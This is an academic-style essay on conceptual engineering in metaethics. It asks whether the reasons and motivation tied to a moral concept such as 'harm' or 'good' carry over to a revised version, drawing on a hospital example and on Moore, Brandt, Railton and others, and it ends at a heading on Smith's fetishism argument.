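# Whether normative authority transfers to a revised moral concept

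## Revising a moral concept, and what its authority consists in

People use moral concepts such as harm, rightness and justice to classify actions, and they treat those classifications as relevant to what they should do. Most people, for example, take the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason not to do it. Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering, the assessment and improvement of concepts, sometimes propose revising a moral concept so that it classifies actions differently. This raises the question of whether the reasons and motivation associated with the old concept carry over to the revised one. A hypothetical hospital case makes the question concrete.

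Suppose a hospital's wards record harm in incompatible ways. One ward logs humiliations, while another logs only injuries. To make the figures comparable, the hospital's safety committee redefines "harm" as measurable loss of healthy life, counted in days. A broken hip counts as harm because the patient loses many healthy days. Then a nurse tells a patient's brother about a diagnosis that the patient had asked her to keep from the family. The treatment doesn't change and the patient loses no healthy life, so under the new definition nobody has harmed the patient. Do the staff now have less reason to keep confidences than they had before the committee changed the definition?

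Almost everyone will say no, and a committee surely cannot abolish a reason by editing a manual. Part of the reason for keeping a confidence may never have depended on harm (the nurse had more or less promised), and the redefinition doesn't affect that part. But the staff also held themselves to a rule against harming patients, and the committee has kept that rule word for word. If the rule had authority over them before, does it have the same authority now? The revision adds cases of harm as well as removing them. If a diabetic patient asks for a slice of birthday cake, and eating it will take a measurable hour off his healthy life, whoever brings the cake harms him in the new sense. Few nurses would think this gives them the kind of reason that the old rule did.

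### What the committee changed

The committee kept the word "harm" but changed the concept, which is a way of thinking. *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) describes concepts roughly as the components of thoughts and leaves rival theories to fill in the rest. A concept ascribes a property. The old concept of harm ascribed something like being set back in a way that matters to one, and the new one ascribes losing measurable healthy life. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. The broken hip belongs to the extension of "harm" before and after the change, the betrayed confidence only before, and the cake only after. Two concepts can ascribe different properties but have the same extension, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are said to do.

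Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, gives two real definitions of torture. The United Nations defines it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering in order to obtain information or to punish. A US Department of Justice definition was much narrower, requiring pain on the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. If a prisoner's treatment caused organ failure, both institutions could truthfully report that the prisoner was tortured. If the suffering was severe but fell below the Department's threshold, their reports would contradict each other.

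Cappelen and Plunkett list four options for someone who finds fault with a concept: live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. Belleri distinguishes improvement from replacement by whether the same concept has changed in a few respects or a numerically new one has taken its place. The distinction matters little for the hospital, because either way the staff now have a revised concept. A revised concept is one that somebody proposes as an improvement on an existing concept or as its successor, usually under the same word and with a somewhat different extension.

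Rudolf Carnap recommended much the same procedure to philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century. In what he called explication, the philosopher replaces a vague or indeterminate concept with a more exact one that serves theory better. According to *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond* (McPherson and Plunkett 2021), P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that philosophers had framed their original questions in ordinary concepts, so an answer framed in the explicated concept answers a new question instead. Critics have since raised this change-of-subject objection against all kinds of proposals that attach a new meaning to an old word.

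The objection has some force in the hospital. If the patient writes to ask whether the nurse's disclosure harmed him, and the committee replies that he lost zero days, it has not answered his question. The objection has less force against the incident log, because the log was meant to give the committee figures it could compare, not to answer the patient's question. But a nurse who fully accepts the log's purpose could still make a different complaint. She has read the memorandum, knows what "harm" now means and uses the word correctly, but she wants to know why the revised concept should guide her when she decides what to tell a patient's brother.

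### Rules that apply without giving reasons

The nurse is asking about normative authority, which a consideration has when it is a real reason to act, rather than a rule that one may ignore without mistake. Philippa Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* illustrates the contrast with rules that hardly anyone takes seriously. A club secretary tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room, then learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and would be delighted to cause a scandal. The secretary need not take anything back, since the rule applied whatever the member wanted. Similarly, etiquette requires one to answer an invitation written in the third person in the third person, and the rule still applies to someone who sensibly decides to ignore it. So a "should" can apply to a person without giving that person any reason to comply.

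Foot turned this into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that every moral "should" supplies a reason simply because it holds regardless of what people want. Either anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules and wording them unconditionally, or unconditional wording does not guarantee reasons and the defender of morality has to say what does. Foot had found nobody who could. In her view, "one ought to be moral" is either the tautology that morally one ought to be moral or a claim relating morality to some other system, such as prudence. She thought that moral considerations give reasons to people who care about things like the relief of suffering, and she saw no way to show that an indifferent person was ignoring a reason.

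Her argument bears on the hospital even if we don't follow her that far. The rule "Staff must not harm patients" is still in the manual, with the same wording and as unconditional as ever. That alone doesn't settle whether the staff still have the reasons they used to have.

McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, invents a rule that you must touch your nose while making any chess move. Every ordinary chess player breaks this rule and can say without confusion that she does not care. The actual rules of chess are harder to dismiss, since a player who claims to be playing chess but not to care how the knight moves seems not to understand what she is doing. But these rules stop applying to her when she stops playing, and even while she plays, they do not give her a reason of the sort at issue. McPherson imagines a game whose players compete to torture a puppy as horribly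 as they can. Someone who finds herself in the middle of this game does not thereby have a reason to torture the puppy.

McPherson also rejects the suggestion that a norm has authority if and only if nobody can escape it by changing what they want. Etiquette is inescapable in this way but still lacks authority. And philosophers in the tradition of Hume, who ground all reasons in an agent's desires, may be wrong, but they do not seem to be misusing the word "reason".

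McPherson approaches the idea of authority through a predicament. In it, you conclude that morality requires you to stay and help, while prudence favours running off with the money, and you still ask what you ought to do. Your "ought" cannot mean "morally ought" or "prudentially ought", because you already have those answers. Learning what honour demands would only give you another consideration to weigh. You want an answer that settles the choice, and McPherson calls the concept you use to ask for it the practical ought. He analyses this concept through the standards for success in the activity of selecting an option non-arbitrarily, which rules out flipping a coin or siding with morality for no reason.

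The nurse is in a similar position. She already knows that there is a reason against telling the brother under the old standard but not under the revised one.

### Doubts about whether there is any such authority

Some philosophers think that the search for a specially authoritative "ought" is a mistake. Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, reviews two earlier arguments to this effect and adds a third. ("Ought simpliciter" is the usual name for what one ought to do full stop, with no "morally" or "prudentially" attached.)

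Baker takes an argument from Evan Tiffany that starts from the many things people cite to justify what they do, such as desires, laws, social norms, beauty, morality, and their own future interests. How a person combines these is a psychological question, but how they should combine them can be answered only from a particular standpoint, and each standpoint is open to criticism from the others. Tiffany still allows people to side with morality, much as a hockey fan sides with the Canucks, without supposing that some deep truth supports them.

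David Copp tries to derive a contradiction from the claim that some standard S outranks all the others. S must outrank them according to some standard. If that standard is S itself, the ranking shows little, since morality also comes first by its own standard, as does self-interest. If it is a different standard, R, then R's ranking matters only if R is the most important standard, and in that case S is not. Baker thinks this argument is incomplete, because the supremacy of S might be a basic fact with nothing further to explain it.

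Baker complains that nobody has said clearly what the special authority is. Talk of force is a metaphor, "authority" and "overriding" come from politics, and "trumping" comes from card games. In the old story, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, so he can safely kill the king and take the throne. He prudentially ought to do this but morally ought not to. Suppose someone tells him that he ought, full stop, to refrain. If this "ought" is special because he ought to heed it over the others, one can ask in which sense he ought to, and the explanation is circular. If it is special because he will in fact act on it, a strong enough desire would do the same, and no further "ought" is needed.

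Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, replies that the sceptics misdescribe the conflict they start from. The judgements that Gyges morally ought to spare the king and that he prudentially ought to kill him can both be true. They would conflict only if each committed Gyges to acting on it, and Brown holds that only a judgement about what he ought to do full stop carries that commitment. The role of this concept in thought is to take a person from "I ought to do this" to the intention to do it. On Brown's view, that role determines what the concept is about, which is whatever makes it appropriate to form the intention. Authority can then be explained without metaphor, as the kind of justification people look for when they deliberate. Baker's appeal to psychology does not quite answer this proposal, since a strong desire would move Gyges without justifying anything.

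Brown admits that the reply rests on two contestable assumptions. The first is that judging that one ought to do something is tied to being committed to doing it. The second is that a concept's role determines its subject matter. A sceptic could accept the role but doubt that anything in the world fits it. Still, McPherson points out a drawback of scepticism. It implies that the person torn between helping and running has no interesting question left, yet people do agonise over such questions after working out what morality and prudence each require.

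*Mere formalities* (2020) defends the contrast between morality and etiquette by treating the rules of etiquette on the model of fiction. On this view, we need to explain why those rules are "not really normative". Woods disagrees in *The Authority of Formality*, holding that etiquette and morality share at least one important kind of normativity, and that philosophers have made manners look bad by using their grandparents' manners as the example.

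If sceptics are right that no consideration has authority full stop, that does not help the committee, because the old concept of harm had no such authority to transfer to the revised one. The nurse would have two standards and would have to choose between them. She could still ask which one serves the things she cares about, and whether she will in fact go on keeping confidences.

### Living by a concept

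The authority discussed so far belongs to considerations, such as the fact that a disclosure would harm a patient. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks about the authority of concepts. Someone who doubts a reason ordinarily asks whether the harmfulness of an act matters in this case, but they can also ask why anyone should think in terms of harm at all. Anyone who proposes a revised concept owes its intended users an answer to this second kind of question, and Queloz calls the task of providing one the authority problem.

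To ask this of a concept, one has to understand it without yet living by it. Queloz borrows a distinction from the philosopher A. W. Moore, whose example is the Sabbath. An ethnographer may know which day is the Sabbath, what people may not do on it, and what happens if they do. She can predict what her hosts will say about lighting a fire. But she does not keep the Sabbath herself, and its prohibitions don't give her pause. Moore calls this disengaged use of the concept. Her hosts use it in an engaged way, living by it and responding to the reasons that come with it. Queloz compares engaged use to looking through a lens, and disengaged use to looking at the lens from the side, which one needs to do to decide whether to look through it.

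The nurse can fill in the new forms as an ethnographer would, applying the revised concept without living by it. She records the hip, leaves out the betrayed confidence, and behaves on the ward as she always has. This is consistent. The committee may want only this, which is very little to ask. If it also wants her to decide what to tell relatives by how many healthy days are at stake, it is asking for engaged use and needs a much better argument.

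Queloz also distinguishes a concept's authority in use from its authority of use. Authority in use means that anyone who uses the concept is answerable for using it correctly. If the nurse records the broken hip as harmless, she has made an error by the standard of the new concept, and disliking the definition is no defense. Authority of use depends on whether she has reason to live by the concept, that is, to respond in her own conduct to the reasons it points to. A concept can have an exact definition, and a trained auditor can catch every misapplication of it, even if she has no reason to live by it. Queloz adds that authority of use comes in degrees and is comparative, since a person can have more reason to live by one concept than by another.

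Queloz proposes that a concept gets its authority from serving the concerns people already have, so making a concept more exact does not by itself give it authority. Queloz's example is the concept of a person, which is vague in everyday use and which some philosophers have tried to make precise to bring order to debates such as the one over abortion. If the precise version permitted infanticide in cases where the everyday concept makes it look abhorrent, nobody would think the added precision justified that. Queloz quotes Wittgenstein's comparison with someone who asks for a bread knife and is given a razor blade because it is sharper. Where people already want exactness above all, as in formal logic, a more exact concept may well have authority, and the hospital's statisticians are perhaps in that position.

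Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, find two possible demands in Queloz's formulation of the authority problem. An answer may require reasons that the people concerned could endorse on reflection, from their own point of view. Or it may require only that there be good reasons for them to adopt the concept, whether or not they can be brought to recognize those reasons. Köhler and Veluwenkamp imagine a community whose concept of marriage excludes same-sex couples. There is decisive reason to widen the concept, but some members have concerns that the wider concept would not serve and might even undermine, so nobody can offer those members a reason that they would accept on their own terms. Köhler and Veluwenkamp think that the community should widen the concept anyway. The case is persuasive about what the community should do, but the resisting members may still sincerely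 ask why they should care, even though a good answer exists.

### What may carry over, and what may not

Transfer means that reasons, motivation or both carry over from an existing concept to its revision. Motivation carries over when the revised concept's verdicts move people as the old one's did. Reasons carry over only if the things the revised concept picks out really count for or against acting, as the things the old one picked out did. A revision may or may not change the concept's extension, meaning what it applies to, and neither outcome settles whether reasons or motivation carry over. The first three cases below vary the hospital example, and the fourth is Köhler and Veluwenkamp's.

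| Revision | Applies to the same things? | Are people still moved? | Do the reasons carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harm" becomes measurable loss of healthy life, and a trainee learns only this definition | No. The betrayed confidence drops out and the cake comes in | Yes. The word still alarms the trainee | Only in part. They do for the broken hip, but the reason to keep confidences no longer comes under "harm" |
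| Outcome codes replace "harm" but ascribe the same property | Yes | No. The codes leave the staff cold | Yes |
| "Harm" becomes whatever the hospital's insurer would pay for, which happens to cover the same events | Yes | Yes | No. The insurer's willingness to pay is not what counts against the act |
| Köhler and Veluwenkamp's community widens "marriage" | No | Not in the group that resists | Yes, since the example stipulates decisive reason for the change |

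The trainee's case is worrying because her old alarm is now attached to the concept's new extension. She is upset about the cake and calm about the disclosure, and nothing seems to her to be missing. Evidently, a word can keep its motivating force when it is applied to new cases, even if the reasons for acting don't apply to them. The outcome codes have the opposite problem, since staff who have every reason to act on a code may feel nothing when they read it.

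Staff who followed the insurer's definition would do nothing wrong as long as the two extensions matched. They might have reason to consult the insurer's list as evidence of which acts harm people, but that would not be a reason to treat the insurer's liability as what matters. The difference would show once the insurer removed an item from its policy. So having the same extension does not guarantee that the reasons carry over.

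### Keeping the topic and keeping the authority

Queloz thinks people want a revised concept to stay on the subject because they want it to keep doing what they needed the old one for. On this view, continuity of subject is an imperfect proxy for authority, so a revised concept can meet the change-of-subject objection without keeping the old concept's authority. A reply can answer the question and still be useless, and some of what people want from a concept is not an answer to any question.

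Köhler and Veluwenkamp likewise recast Strawson's challenge as a demand to preserve whatever made the concept matter. Someone might revise "free will" so that it no longer conflicts with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They point out that this revision would be futile if it discarded the reasons people had for worrying about the conflict. McPherson and Plunkett think keeping the topic has some value, but they count it as one desideratum among several and allow that a sensible proposal may deliberately change the topic.

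Another difficulty is that nobody can say very firmly when a topic has changed. Belleri imagines a journalist comparing the United Nations and Justice Department reports on the prisoner. For some purposes the journalist will say that both reports concern torture and agree, and for others that they describe different kinds of treatment. Belleri doubts that there is a determinate answer to whether the topic is the same. The prisoner's pain counted against inflicting it however the journalist describes the reports, so the reasons against the treatment can hardly depend on that description.

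The hospital example can also show one achievement without the other. Suppose the committee drops "harm" and asks the staff to think instead about breaches of care, which include injuries, humiliations and betrayed confidences. A nurse who reports a breach of care has not said whether anyone suffered harm, so the subject has changed. The staff may nevertheless have excellent reason to live by the new concept. McPherson and Plunkett supply an example of the opposite case, though they use it to make a different point. Near the start of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates examines the account that justice means doing good to one's friends and ill to one's enemies. A reader may wonder whether this is a bizarre view about justice or a theory of something else. The reader can accept that it is a view about justice, understand "justice" in that sense for the sake of argument, and still see no reason to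 treat anybody badly.

The nurse can likewise grant that the committee has offered an account of harm, rather than of something else, and still ask why the fact that no healthy days are lost should make it all right to tell the brother. G. E. Moore asked a question of much the same form about proposed definitions of "good".

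## Reforming definitions of "good" and the question they leave open

In *Principia Ethica* (1903) Moore considered the view that "good" just means "pleasant". He pointed out that someone who has noticed that an action is pleasant may go on to ask whether it is good, and that there is nothing confused about asking. Philosophers call this an open question, meaning one that a competent and informed person can still sensibly ask with the proposed definition in front of her. The argument is short:

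1. If "good" means "pleasant", then asking whether a pleasant thing is good is the same as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
2. Nobody who understands the words can seriously wonder whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
3. People who understand the words can seriously wonder whether a pleasant thing is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore expected every other definition to fail in the same way. *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) quotes his advice to try them one after another, and his remark that someone who asks whether pleasure is good "is not merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant". He concluded that "good" has a meaning of its own. Pigden recounts in *Desiring to Desire* that Moore also tried a much subtler definition, on which "good" means what we desire to desire. Moore allowed that "good" might seem to mean this, but rejected the definition because we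 can still wonder whether what we desire to desire is good. The philosopher David Lewis defended a theory of roughly this kind in 1989, acknowledging that Moore had warned against it.

The standard reply to Moore is that an open question shows at most that two concepts differ. A brewer in 1600 who used the word "water" competently could sensibly have doubted someone who told him it was H₂O, even though it was. To show that goodness is a different property from pleasantness, Moore needs the further premise that different concepts never ascribe the same property, and water is a counterexample to that premise.

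Bloomfield (2003), in *The Rules of "Goodness"*, describes how a group of philosophers known as the Cornell realists applied an account of the word "water" to ethics. On their view, speakers used "water" for a certain substance long before anyone knew its composition, and "good" likewise picked out something whose nature people could investigate later. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) accepts much of the comparison but notes that people defer to chemists about what water really is, while they neither defer to any science about what is good nor think that they should.

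The water reply can at best help someone who claims to have discovered what goodness was all along. It doesn't help the hospital committee, because the committee decided that harm would be the loss of healthy days from then on, rather than discovering that it always had been.

### Changing the meaning on purpose

A reforming definition recommends a new meaning for an old word and doesn't claim that speakers already use the word that way. Moore's open question argument therefore doesn't refute such a definition, since someone who proposes one can accept the argument's conclusion. Brandt (1963), in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, separates the analysis of what ethical words actually mean from "making useful recommendations for change in meaning or use". He also attacks the assumption that moral philosophers must finish the analysis before they can give sensible guidance. Railton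 (1986), in *Moral Realism*, admits that his own definitions leave open questions that he cannot close, since nobody can prove or disprove a definition. But he thinks such questions can be "more or less disturbing", depending on how well the definition does its job.

When these questions are disturbing, it is because they have a practical version: why pursue what is good in the new sense? This is the nurse's complaint rather than Strawson's. An author reporting the existing meaning of "good" could answer that people had been pursuing the same thing all along under that name. A reformer can say this at most about the cases where the old and new extensions overlap.

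### Brandt's replacement for "good"

Brandt outlined an answer in 1963. He called a policy or preference rational for a person if that person would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all the relevant knowledge vividly present and no mistakes of logic. For example, he thought that a perfectly knowledgeable person would not prefer a smaller good today to a larger one next week merely because it comes sooner. Someone who has this preference probably finds the later good harder to imagine, or forgets that he will be the one to enjoy it.

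In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned the outline into a procedure, which Sennett describes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. Brandt starts with intrinsic desires and aversions, those that would persist if the person set aside all thought of consequences. He then supposes that the person undergoes what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, repeatedly confronting the desire with relevant information "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". The name is misleading, because Brandt leaves out most of what therapists do. He excludes the prestige of the therapist, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, since any of these could introduce someone's values along with the facts. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it, and irrational otherwise.

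Suppose a man has disliked dogs since one bit him when he was four. He doesn't expect another bite but finds a dog's company unpleasant in itself, so his aversion is intrinsic. Under Brandt's test, he must repeatedly call the relevant facts to mind when they might make a difference, such as when his neighbour's spaniel comes up the path. He might recall that the spaniel is fourteen and nearly toothless, and that the dog that bit him had spent three days on a chain. Nobody may pay him to pat the spaniel, teach him to breathe slowly, or tell him that a grown man should be ashamed. Brandt counts the aversion as irrational if it fades under this test and rational if it persists, in which case he has no further objection to it.

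Brandt then proposes to replace questions about what is good with questions about what is rationally desired. He claims that any identifiable point made by a sentence containing "good", in the uses that have mattered to philosophy, can also be made by a sentence about rational desire that contains no value words. He also claims that talk of rational desire lets us say things that "good" does not. Sennett reasonably treats the first claim as the main thesis. If it is true, we lose nothing by giving up questions about what is good.

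Brandt knew that some desires learned very early might resist any amount of information, and he accepted the consequence: "By my definition these qualify as rational." Sennett objects with the examples of a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job. If information doesn't remove their cravings, Brandt's definition counts the cravings as rational, but Sennett thinks these are paradigms of irrationality.

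The objection is less damaging than it looks, because Sennett moves from the craving to the behaviour. The alcoholic presumably also wants his family back, and that desire may survive exposure to the facts too. Brandt can say that the craving is rational in his sense but the next drink is a bad choice, given everything else the man wants. But if "rationally desired" replaces "good", satisfying the craving is still good in itself, though other goods outweigh it. Many people who have fought a compulsion would deny that satisfying it was good in itself at all.

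Sennett also makes the deeper criticism that Brandt gives no argument for sorting all desires into rational and irrational. One could just as well sort them into those that information would create or strengthen, those it would destroy, and those it would leave unchanged. Desires that information would strengthen have something in their favour, but those it would leave unchanged have merely not been discredited. The man who still dislikes the spaniel after a month of vivid reflection hasn't obviously learned that avoiding dogs is good.

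### What the new question leaves out

In the 1963 lecture, Brandt said that if a man knows what he would choose with all the relevant facts vividly in mind, it is "devoid of all sense" to ask further whether that choice is rational. He allowed that we may know it is our duty to do something and still ask whether doing it is reasonable when it conflicts with self-interest.

Brandt added that he meant this "at least in my sense" of the word, and in that sense his definition closes the question. The hospital committee could close its own question just as easily, by pointing out that an act that takes away no healthy days cannot do harm in the committee's sense. That would not answer the nurse, whose question was not about harm in that sense.

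Brandt has a better argument in the same lecture. Finding out what a person would choose with full knowledge and no mistakes of logic applies facts and logic to the choice as far as they will go. Someone who has all that and still asks whether the choice is reasonable can't be asking for more evidence or a check on her reasoning, so Brandt can fairly challenge her to say what she does want. She might be asking about duty, and he allows that people can wonder whether it is their duty to make a choice that is rational for them. But he thinks that what is "clear and important" in questions of duty amounts, or very nearly amounts, to another question about rational choice, such as which rules a knowledgeable person with a normal degree of altruism would want in other people's consciences.

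The objection to this strategy that later writers cite most often comes from Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. McPherson and Plunkett credit him with arguing that such a definition fails to preserve important aspects of the normative role of "good", that is, the part the concept plays in deliberation and evaluation. They add that he directs the argument at Brandt but thinks it makes trouble for related proposals, including Railton's. Against Brandt's claim that nothing important goes missing, an objection of this kind needs three premises:

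1. We have reason to accept the new question in place of the old one only if it captures what was important in the old one.
2. It was important that the old question was a deliberative one, so that a person who concluded that something was good had already found something to be said for pursuing it.
3. The answer to the new question is a prediction about what a person would want after a certain course of treatment, and she can accept the prediction without having found anything to be said for pursuing the thing.

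It follows that we don't yet have reason to make the exchange.

Brandt can hardly deny the first premise, because he relies on it to recommend the definition. He could deny the second by saying that the deliberative part of the old question was never clear enough to count as an identifiable point. Sennett suspects that Brandt would do something like this, and would count as identifiable only what he can already put into descriptive language. The thesis would then be true but trivial, and someone who cared about the deliberative part would be no better off.

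Brandt's best course is to deny the third premise. People usually care when they learn that one of their desires would disappear if they looked hard at the facts. A woman who learns this about her desire to move to the coast will probably think twice about selling her house. But Brandt needs to show more than that such news tends to affect people. In the lecture, he says that an alcoholic who believes another drink would be irrational, and takes it anyway, has a problem with motivation and not with what is reasonable. If what motivates someone can differ from what is reasonable in that case, it can differ here too. Brandt therefore has to show that a desire's surviving the facts counts in favor of acting on it.

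Velleman also figures in a separate dispute about whether the treatment has a definite outcome. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and himself among the philosophers who doubted that anyone could have a full and accurate impression of every life open to them. Sobel's example was first kisses. After a few of them, a person can no longer find out what another would have been like as a first. Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" raises a similar difficulty, since the man with the spaniel might watch a film of the dog sleeping or study a graph of bites per thousand dogs, and the two might leave him with different aversions.

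### Railton's idealised adviser

Railton's 1986 definition concerns what is good for a particular person, A, apart from morality. He finds A's actual wants inadequate for defining this, because people want things out of ignorance and confusion and often regret it. So he imagines an improved version of A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and reasons from ends to means without error. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual position.

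Railton doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because the answer might be useless to A. A+ already has all the information there is, so he presumably doesn't want more, but A may badly need some.

Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels wretched and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows how much Lonnie will dislike drinking clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. So, by Railton's definition, clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Railton uses the two cases to show that his definition can help explain how people's lives go, because this depends partly on how closely their wants match their interests.

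Railton also requires a reforming definition to capture as much of the old term's normative force as possible, by letting the term keep its central evaluative roles. The definition must express a recognisable notion of goodness and plausibly connect what is good with what would motivate people who are willing to scrutinise themselves. Suppose someone wants a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good. If she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it, her worry would presumably ease, and if she learned the opposite it would grow. Railton concedes that logic and reason may not require this adjustment and that it may be "merely psychological", but he thinks a naturalistic theory of value should start from psychological facts of this kind.

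In Lonnie's case the practical question hardly arises. Once he learns that he is dehydrated, he has all the reason he needs to put down the milk. But he would have that reason even if nobody had ever mentioned Lonnie-Plus, whose wishes seem to add nothing. Railton partly agrees, since he holds that the facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances give him an interest in clear fluids, and that this interest explains what Lonnie-Plus would want, not the other way round.

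The question is more pressing when the facts about a person are less agreeable. Railton admits that some people may be constituted so that they cannot flourish without things we find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad, or aesthetically worthless, than deny that they are good for the person. A man who learned this about himself could accept Railton's definition and still seriously doubt whether he had any reason to pursue his good.

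Railton's definition of moral rightness has a different limit. He accepts that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. Roughly, he defines an act as right if it is rational from an impartial point of view that takes account of the interests of everyone it may affect. He borrows Hume's example of the "sensible knave", who breaks his word and steals whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice and uses the concept to predict what other people will do. He agrees that his own conduct is unjust and asks, "But what is that to me?" Railton does not think that the knave has misunderstood anything.

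That is less than normative authority, but Railton doesn't regard it as a loss. He thinks that an "ought" can apply to people who have no reason to heed it, just as a contradiction among someone's most trivial beliefs is a logical error even if he would be foolish to spend his life looking for it. And most people do care whether they can justify their conduct from more than their own point of view. Someone who believes that an act's being "right" has always given everyone a reason to do it will reply that the definition omits the most important part of the word's meaning. Their disagreement about whether the revised concept keeps the old one's authority comes largely from a disagreement about how much authority the old one had.

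### Why an idealised person's desires should matter

Brandt and Railton both appeal to the desires people would have if they knew more, rather than the desires they actually have. In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this. According to Sobel's reply to Enoch, the challenge starts from an analogy with a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure the battery is charged, because there is a right answer and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, checking the battery would be pointless, because any reading would be correct.

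The analogy creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks that desires make things good for us. If there are facts about what is good that don't depend on our desires, it makes sense to improve the desires so that they track those facts, but then the desires don't make anything good. If there are no such facts, it isn't clear why the improved desires should have more authority than the original ones. People sometimes want what is bad for them, as when they desperately want to marry the wrong person. Idealising their desires could correct for this, but Enoch objects that it is ad hoc to choose an idealisation because its results match what we already believe. He adds that Railton's own motive counts against idealising. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her and not be "intolerably alienating", and Enoch takes that to be a point about the person as she actually is.

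Sobel replies that a misinformed desire is in a sense not for its object. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing how badly they would get on, wants a marriage she couldn't have. If she would still want to marry after getting an accurate impression of what the marriage would be like, then she wants the actual marriage. The idealisation improves her grasp of ordinary facts about the options, so it doesn't presuppose any facts about value. Sobel compares it to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers have people rinse their mouths between flavours but have no view about which flavour ought to win. He also doesn't think that a good must be alienating because the person doesn't yet want it. A parent who tells a child to try something because she might like it is appealing to the child's own tastes.

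This answers the practical question well in some cases. The woman has a reason to care what she would want with better information, because she cares about the marriage and not about her mistaken picture of it. The answer is less convincing for the compulsive eater, who may see exactly what he wants and wish he didn't want it. Sobel also defends it only for a person's own well-being, and it doesn't explain why a nurse should care what her patient would want if he were fully informed.

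Enoch grants that his argument does not count against a revisionary account, which admits that our ordinary thinking about value is partly confused and proposes something better. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis generally offered their accounts in this spirit. Such a reviser can appeal to what people already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more afterwards.

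Enoch explains this habit by saying that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in independent facts about value and think that fuller imagination brings them closer to those facts. A reviser keeps the habit but discards the belief. Someone who examined her desires only to get closer to such facts may fairly ask why she should continue once she is told there are none. The exception answers the charge that the revisionary theory is ad hoc, but it doesn't answer her question. Sobel's remark about wanting the thing itself is probably the best answer she will get, though *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, continues to criticize theories that privilege some of our responses over others.

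### Keeping the conversation or keeping the role

McPherson and Plunkett use Railton's definition to test their account of when a change of meaning preserves the topic. They think several kinds of continuity matter. Some concern communication, namely whether people still understand one another when they use the word, whether their disputes are about more than the word, and whether they can use it to report what earlier speakers believed. Others concern how much of the word's content a revision preserves, and whether people can still talk about what mattered to them when they used it. The last kind concerns the inferences that competent speakers habitually draw. On the hospital's wards, people used to infer fairly naturally from "he was harmed" that somebody should apologise to him, but it would be absurd to conclude this about the man who asked for birthday cake.

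All of these come in degrees, and a revision can do well on one and badly on another. McPherson and Plunkett describe two ways Railton's proposal might turn out. In one, people still discuss what is good for them without confusion, and can say things like "Railton has a different view about goodness than Kant", but the word has lost the normative role that really mattered. In the other, the word keeps its role in deliberation, but people constantly misunderstand one another. Whether the topic has survived then depends on what the people discussing it care about. Those who want "good" to guide deliberation can truly say that only the second outcome preserves the topic, while those who mainly need the word for discussion and coordination can truly say that only the first does.

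McPherson and Plunkett don't say which outcome to expect. They even leave open whether Railton's definition changes the meaning of "good" at all, since on some theories of meaning it comes close to what the word already means. They observe that verbal disputes are worst while only some speakers have adopted a new meaning. If the revision makes it harder to talk about what used to matter, they add, that loss is most striking once everyone has adopted it.

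This makes the first outcome more worrying than the second. People who constantly misunderstand one another will notice that something has gone wrong and can go back to the old definition. If they still understand one another and "good" has lost only its normative role, they may no longer have the words to object.

Even the second outcome doesn't guarantee that the new concept has authority, because people might give it the old concept's role in their deliberation for poor reasons or for no reason, as the hospital's trainee did with "harm".

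## Whether motivation follows the word, the concept or the things it picks out

The hospital's staff may accept the new definition of "harm" and still say that they want not to harm anyone. Whether this wish now keeps them from passing on a diagnosis, or only from handing out cake, depends on what they want. *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* illustrates the ambiguity with the sentence "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger". Jules may have seen a particular burger and want it, without knowing that it is a Big Kahuna. Or he may have heard of Big Kahuna burgers and want one, with no particular burger in mind. Philosophers call the first desire de re, because it concerns a thing, and the second de dicto, because it concerns whatever fits a description.

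Moral motivation divides in the same way. A person with de re moral motivation wants the particular things that are in fact right, such as a friend's safety, while one with de dicto moral motivation wants to do what is right under that description. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, quotes James Dreier's observation that someone can want to do what is right with no idea what that is. If she has the wrong idea of what is right, this desire will lead her to act wrongly.

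### Smith's fetishism argument

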